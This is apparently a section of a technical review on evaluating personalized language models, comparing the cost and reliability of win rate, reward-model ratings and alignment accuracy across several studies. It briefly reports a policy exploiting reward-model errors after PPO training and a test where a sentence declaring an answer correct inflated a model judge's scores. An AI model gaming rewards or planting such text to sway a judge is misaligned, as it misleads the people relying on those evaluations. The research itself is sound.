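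Suppose an evaluator tests five personalized systems and a generic baseline on 2,000 prompts, 20 from each of 100 users. The table compares a short profile of 200 tokens with a long history of 10,000 tokens. It assumes 100 tokens for each question, 400 for each answer and 200 for the judge's instructions.

| Step | Calls or passes | Input tokens, short profile | Input tokens, long history |
|---|---|---|---|
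| Writing the outputs, for win rate or rating | 12,000 | 3 million | 101 million |
| Win rate against the baseline, both orders | 20,000 | 26 million | 222 million |
| Win rate for all 15 pairings, both orders | 60,000 | 78 million | 666 million |
| Rating | 12,000 | 8 million | 126 million |
| Likelihood-based accuracy | 24,000 | 16 million | 212 million |

The systems also must generate about 5 million tokens of answers for win rate and rating, while likelihood-based accuracy needs no generation. A win rate against the baseline uses about three times as many input tokens as rating when the profile is short, but less than twice as many when the history is long, because the history then makes up most of the input in every call. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, judging all 15 pairings costs $78 with the short profile and $666 with the long history, excluding the judge's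 output. Summarizing the history would eliminate most of this added cost, although it can change the scores.

Most of the fixed cost pays for people's time. Likelihood-based accuracy needs 2,000 labelled pairs. If each takes a user two minutes and the evaluator pays $15 an hour, the labels cost $1,000. A personalized reward model may need far more. LoRe's largest simulated test used 45,000 choices, and collecting that many from real people would cost $22,500 at the same rate. A day of training on four GPUs rented at $1 an hour each would cost $96. Public datasets can remove most of the labelling cost if their users resemble the ones the system will serve.

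### Is win rate still expensive?

Guan and colleagues called win rate computationally expensive in March 2025, but the same level of AI performance has since become much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a judging job that cost $1,000 in March 2025 would have cost about $21 in September 2026.

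Their main example is a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. It cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. If a judge call with a short profile costs about as much as one of these questions, the bills are:

| | At $0.30 per call | At $0.0004 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the baseline | $6,000 | $8 |
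| Win rate for all pairings | $18,000 | $24 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and a cheap model that does well on science questions may still be poor at guessing what someone likes. The price decline also varies by task and slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a performance level is new to 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. An evaluator who always switches to the newest, most capable judge may not save anything.

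The cost of judge calls is no longer a good reason to avoid win rate in an evaluation of this size. Rating uses less computation, but at these prices the saving would not cover the cost of collecting data for a new reward model. The difference matters more when someone needs millions of scores, for example to train a system or to choose among many candidate answers for every prompt.

Win rate is also awkward to update. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) points out that an upgraded system must be compared again with all its rivals. In the budget above, that means 20,000 new judge calls for all pairings, or $8 at $0.0004 per call, compared with 2,000 new ratings.

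First-person judgments haven't become cheaper in the same way. If the 100 users compared every system with the baseline themselves, each would make 100 comparisons, which would take more than three hours at two minutes each, and the total cost would be $5,000. Five comparisons per user would cost $250 and would be enough to measure the judge's agreement with users to within about 5 points. That is probably a better use of money than more judge calls on the same items. With a within-user correlation of 0.1, spreading the 2,000 items over 200 users instead of 100 would raise the effective number of comparisons from 690 to about 1,050 without more judge calls.

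## Whether the scores agree and predict good outputs

Win rate, reward-model rating and alignment accuracy can rank the same systems in different orders. Recent experiments, most of them small, suggest that none of the three reliably predicts which system writes the best text for a user.

### When win rate and rating disagree

Suppose a reward model rates System B 0.1 points above System A on seven prompts and 1.0 point below it on three. B wins 70% of the comparisons but has the lower mean rating:

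average difference = (7 × 0.1 − 3 × 1.0) / 10 = −0.23

If a judge always picks the slightly better answer, the win rate counts each narrow lead as a full win. In the mean rating, three large losses outweigh seven small gains. If the ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model, the user would choose B about 52% of the time on each of the seven prompts and 27% of the time on the other three. That comes to 45% overall, so the mean predicts the user's choices better than the win rate does here.

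Chen and colleagues reported a real reversal in their tests of PAD, which uses a personalized reward to guide a model's text. The table compares two of the older methods they tested on the P-Soups prompts. MORLHF trains one model by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, and Personalized Soups is the merged-models method of Jang and colleagues. Three reward models scored the outputs, and GPT-4 compared them with the outputs of the base model:

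| | Base model: reward | MORLHF: reward | MORLHF: win rate | Personalized Soups: reward | Personalized Soups: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.06 | 0.91 | 14% | −0.72 | 72% |
| Harmlessness | 0.83 | 0.84 | 4% | 0.73 | 92% |
| Humor | −0.93 | 0.28 | 82% | −0.30 | 80% |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.68 | 33% | −0.09 | 81% |

Across all 13 configurations in the comparison, the rank correlation between average reward and win rate is close to zero. The most extreme cases are MORLHF, which has a higher average reward than the base model but loses to it two times out of three, and Personalized Soups, which has a lower average reward than the base model but beats it 81% of the time. PAD came first on both measures, so the paper's main conclusion holds on either one.

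One possible cause of the reversal is the reward model used to score helpfulness. Its scores alone account for 70% of the gap in average reward, and it was built on GPT-2 Large, which was already old and weak. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model that Chen and colleagues also used, gave Personalized Soups the higher score on both helpfulness and harmlessness, in agreement with GPT-4. This suggests that the older reward model was wrong about some outputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward scores sometimes conflict with GPT-4's verdicts and may be unreliable.

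The average also gives more influence to reward models whose scores vary more. Harmlessness scores ranged only from 0.54 to 1.03 across the methods, while humor scores ranged from −1.39 to 1.50. GPT-4 judged one of the two methods far more harmless than the other, but that difference hardly affects their average rewards.

Both evaluators may also have measured general quality. The reward models were general-purpose, and the sample prompt for GPT-4 lists accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail but doesn't mention a user's preferences. So neither score is good evidence of what a particular person would like.

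A few large losses can also make the average score and win rate disagree, as in the example with Systems A and B. When Chen and colleagues applied PAD to Llama-2-7b-chat, the average humor score fell from 1.38 to 1.08, but GPT-4 preferred the PAD version on humor 56% of the time.

To find the cause, an evaluator can count how often the reward model rates B above A. If it does so on most prompts, the reward model and the judge agree about the usual winner, and the conflict comes from averaging. If it usually rates A higher, the reward model and the judge disagree about the outputs themselves, and someone needs to read them.

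### Rating and choosing between the same responses

People's ratings of responses also often disagree with their choices between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the chosen one. For human annotators, ratings and choices agreed on only 41% of 500 pairs.

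Most of these mismatches involve a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The two formats produced opposite preferences on only 14% of pairs. If a tie in just one format counts as half agreement, the formats agree 63% of the time, the same rate as different people who all made direct choices. Much of the inconsistency may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

The format can still change the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues built two systems from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Each wrote 64 responses to a prompt and kept the one that its reward model scored highest, a method known as *best-of-N*. One reward model had learned from ratings and the other from choices. The researchers measured how much each system improved on Alpaca's ordinary outputs in win rate against DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model:

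| How people evaluated the outputs | Gain, reward model trained on ratings | Gain, reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two outputs | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating each output | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The system trained on choices leads clearly when people choose, but trails by 0.7 points when they rate. With 553 prompts, that difference is too small to mean anything, so the ratings amount to a tie. The conclusion therefore depends on the format, although the ranking does not fully reverse.

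### From accurate ranking to better text

A reward model can rank stored responses accurately and still be of little help in writing new ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this with *reward-guided decoding*, in which a reward model influences every token. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the procedure picks the one with the highest score:

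score = log-probability + λ · reward

The setting λ controls the strength of the guidance. Suppose the public-speaking answer could start with "Aristotle", which has a log-probability of −0.7 and a reward of −0.5 for the practical user, or with "Practice", which has −1.0 and 0.2. Without guidance, the answer starts with "Aristotle". With λ at 1, the log-probability and reward add up to −0.8 for "Practice" and −1.2 for "Aristotle", so the answer starts with "Practice". This approach is attractive because all users can share one language model.

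The experiments covered several personalized reward models, including LoRe, VPL, PAL and PReF (the method of Shenfeld and colleagues), as well as generic reward models trained on everyone's choices. The researchers measured every reward model's accuracy. They also measured what they call *policy accuracy*, which is likelihood-based accuracy with the weighted reward added to each token's log-probability, so it tests the language model and the reward model together. They did this for every reward model except PAL, which doesn't support this kind of guidance.

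| Dataset | New users | Choices per new user | Language models (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 31 | 100 | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
| PRISM | 139 | 14.5 on average | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP | 126 | 49 on average | 0.5 to 7 billion |

On TL;DR, the two kinds of accuracy had a Kendall's tau of 0.31 with the smallest language model and less than 0.1 with the two larger ones. These are the average results with the largest:

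| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network per user, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| A small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Generic | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM, a generic model that scores each token | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Generic, with rewards averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 62.5% |
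| No reward model | | 64.6% |

LoRe is the only one of the eight reward models that does well on both its own accuracy and policy accuracy. Among the other seven, the less accurate reward models tend to have higher policy accuracy. All seven also have lower policy accuracy than the unguided language model. The guidance may have done harm, but some of the shortfall could come from a difference in scoring, because the researchers used the mean log-probability per token for the unguided model and the sum, which favours short responses, for the guided ones.

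The correlation on PRISM was also weak, with a tau between 0.17 and 0.29. The paper says that VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite a reward-model accuracy 9.5 points below the generic model's, but this holds only for the two smaller language models. With the two larger ones, the generic model was slightly ahead on policy accuracy as well.

### Comparing outputs with titles that users wrote

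Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from research papers. The prompt is an abstract, the preferred response is the title that the author gave the paper, and the rejected response is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. An earlier version used titles written by a language model as the rejected responses, but a simple classifier could recognize them as machine-written.

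Each system then wrote its own title for the abstract, and the researchers compared it with the author's title using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter language model. The win rate is the share of titles that each reward model scored above the unguided model's title.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Win rate by its own scores | ROUGE-1 |
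|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.0% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 85.0% | 65.8% | 96.3% | 39.7 |
| Generic, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 36.4 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 71.3% | 100% | 43.3 |
| A small network per user, averaged version | 67.3% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 45.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 68.8% | 56.1% | 45.0 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 36.0 |
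| No guidance | | | | 44.9 |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | | | | 46.8 |

None of the first three columns predicts the last one. The generic reward model and LoRe differ by 19 points in accuracy but led to the same overlap with the authors' titles. Across the four sizes of language model, tau between ROUGE-1 and each other measure was between −0.02 and −0.19.

Putting the user's most relevant past choices in the prompt, without any reward model, gave the best results. This scored 48.9 with the 7-billion-parameter language model, compared with 46.0 for the best reward-guided method, but it didn't help with the smallest model. Rezk and colleagues recommend this simpler approach for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

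The evidence is weaker than the "crisis" in their title suggests. With only nine guided methods, a tau near zero has a margin of error of about 0.5 in either direction, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The reward models were all small, with about half a billion parameters or fewer. The team also had to change some methods. They rebuilt PReF, which normally scores pairs, to score single responses, and they ran one version of LoRe without the pretrained reward model it was designed to use.

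Titles are also an odd test of personal taste, because the rejected title belongs to another paper. A model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. This probably explains why generic reward models reached 85%. There is little reason to expect that skill to predict whether a system can imitate someone's style. ROUGE-1 is a crude measure too, since an author might be happy with a title that shares few words with their own.

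The choice of λ may also have made the methods look more alike. On Pref-LaMP, the researchers chose λ partly for high ROUGE-1, so a reward model that damaged the text could have very little influence. Four of the guided methods in the table score within 0.2 points of one another, as they would if the guidance changed the titles only slightly.

The PRISM results are the least certain. Computing policy accuracy took so long that the team used only 139 pairs, one per new user. The generic reward model was 77.9% accurate on this subset but 64.5% accurate on the full test set. Every other reward model was also less accurate on the full set, so the subset was probably unusually easy. The generic model ranked first on both, but its lead over PReF was 3.6 points on the subset and 1.8 on the full set.

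These problems make it hard to say how weak the relationship is. The experiments show that large differences in reward-model accuracy can make no visible difference to the output, at least with small models and reward-guided decoding. This method is also difficult for most reward models, because they are trained on complete responses but must score unfinished ones. GenARM was designed to score text token by token, but it didn't produce better titles.

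### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is *circular* if the model that scores the outputs also helped to produce them. GenARM's win rate of 100% in the table is circular because it comes from GenARM's own scores. By those scores, GenARM improved every title, but its titles shared slightly fewer words with the authors' own titles than the unguided titles did.

For example, suppose a reward model gives each answer a random score, and a system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An evaluator then uses the same reward model to compare that answer with a new one from the same system. The selected answer will win 16 times out of 17, a win rate of 94%, even though users would have no reason to prefer it.

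Real reward models are better than random, but every score includes some error, so choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for favourable errors. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 points above average. Evaluating that answer with the same reward model would therefore overstate its quality by about 1.25 points.

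An evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the first model's would give 1.25 on average, because selecting the answer did not favor that evaluator's errors. If its errors had a 0.5 correlation with the first model's, it would give about 1.9. A second reward model trained on the same data is therefore only a partial remedy. An evaluator with different training data and a different base model is a better choice. It should also have had no role in training the system, guiding its text or choosing its settings. Even then, the two evaluators may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so some first-person judgments are still necessary.

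PAD shows how independent scores can reveal when guidance is too strong. One reward model guided the text, and separate ones scored it. As Chen and colleagues strengthened the guidance, the scores rose at first, but past a certain point helpfulness and harmlessness declined. They chose the final strength using reward scores on validation data, so their published reward scores, unlike GPT-4's verdicts, aren't completely independent of that choice.

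Reward-model accuracy on stored pairs avoids this circularity because the reward model had no part in writing the responses. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make accuracy a good predictor of what the system will write.

### A more favourable result

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether accuracy on its pairs predicts better outputs. The researchers used each of six general reward models in two ways with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The reward model picked one of 16 responses in the best-of-N test, and it supplied the reward for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in the second test. A larger language model then scored the results against each user's criteria.

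| Reward model | Average accuracy | Accuracy rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Accuracy on the new benchmark had a Spearman correlation with output quality of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For older personalized benchmarks, made from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The new benchmark also correctly identified the best reward model, which is often what matters in practice.

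The correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are weak, although the paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will perform. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The paper defends its rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on hundreds of pairs. This makes the accuracies precise, but each correlation is still calculated from only six points. Without InternLM2 1.8B, which was barely more accurate than guessing but came second in both tests, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

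The comparison with the older benchmarks also gave the new one an advantage. The judge scored outputs on the new benchmark's questions, using the same criteria that the researchers had used to create its response pairs, while the older benchmarks use other people's questions and preferences. The new benchmark should therefore predict these scores better even if it is no better at predicting users' satisfaction. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the pairs, but those raters also used the criteria, and the pairs were designed to differ sharply on them.

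After PPO training with two of the six reward models, the system satisfied users' criteria less well than before. Training omitted the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the system could exploit errors in the reward. InternLM2 20B led to the worst result, even though its accuracy was only five points below the best reward model's.

### Evidence from people

Few studies have compared automatic scores with users' own satisfaction. In the clearest recent one, by Balepur and colleagues, the judges couldn't predict which outputs 21 researchers had disliked. The study's system had the best or second-best score on four of five automatic measures of report quality, but the interviews revealed nine kinds of flaw that those measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise and suggestions that strayed from the question.

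The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 73% of users' strong preferences, a somewhat more encouraging result. Neither study compared likelihood-based accuracy with satisfaction.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues found that model judges gave personalized answers inflated scores, and that reward models trained on human ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings. Agreement between automatic evaluators can also mislead. When five language models in the study decided which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt, they agreed strongly with one another but marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did.

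Part of the inflation may come from general quality and a personal tone. *APM* (2026) used a model judge to score how well answers were personalized. Answers from a model with 27 billion parameters scored 16% to 30% higher than those from one with 0.8 billion, although neither model had any information about the user. Instructing a model to write as if it knew the user well also raised its scores. These automatic scores could therefore all rise after a switch to a better model, even if the answers suited individual users no better.

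### Checking against the user's own words

When first-person judgments of new outputs aren't available, evaluators can compare the output with something the user wrote. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, describe a more careful way to do this than counting shared words. A language model performs each step:

1. It lists the points made in the user's text and in the system's output, with the sentences that support each one.
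2. It matches points that appear in both texts.
3. For each match, it decides whether the supporting sentences agree in content and whether they agree in style.

Suppose a user's review of a vacuum cleaner covers battery life, price, weight and noise. A system's version covers the first three, plus colour and packaging. The content agrees on all three shared points, but the style agrees on only one. Giving content and style half a point each, the matches earn 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 points. Dividing by the four points in the user's text gives a *recall* of 0.5, and dividing by the five in the system's text gives a *precision* of 0.4. The final score is their harmonic mean:

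2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44

Precision was low because the system added things the user left out, and recall was low because it missed things the user cared about. A person can read the explanation for each match to check where the system lost points.

To test ExPerT, Salemi and colleagues showed annotators two outputs and the user's own text, and asked which output was closer to it in content and style. ExPerT agreed with the majority 74% of the time. G-Eval, a judge that gives each output an overall score, agreed 69% of the time, and ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1 that also considers word order, agreed only 50% of the time. The test had just 100 cases, so ExPerT's lead over G-Eval could be due to chance. The researchers also picked cases where the metrics disagreed, which lowers the figures. Even so, ROUGE-L's result is a reason for caution about the overlap scores in Rezk and colleagues'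 experiments, although such scores may work differently for short titles than for long reviews.

ExPerT was also harder to manipulate. Adding a sentence that declared the answer 100% right raised another model judge's scores by up to 24% but lowered ExPerT's. But the annotators weren't the users, and they judged how similar the outputs were to the users' own writing, not whether the users would be satisfied. A user who writes rambling reviews might still be very happy with a concise one.

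The other option is to score the output against the user's explicit criteria, as the judge in *Personalized RewardBench* does. The practical user might ask for specific techniques, an example and no history. Many different answers can meet those criteria, whereas a comparison with one reference text penalizes good answers that take another approach. But the list of criteria can be incomplete. For example, it might omit the requirement that the answer stay on the question. A system that has seen the list can also repeat its wording without giving useful advice.

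Measuring similarity to the user's own text makes most sense when the system writes on the user's behalf, as with an email or a review. It works less well for advice, because someone who asks how to improve their public speaking usually can't write the ideal answer. They can say what they want from the answer, so explicit criteria are a better check for such questions.
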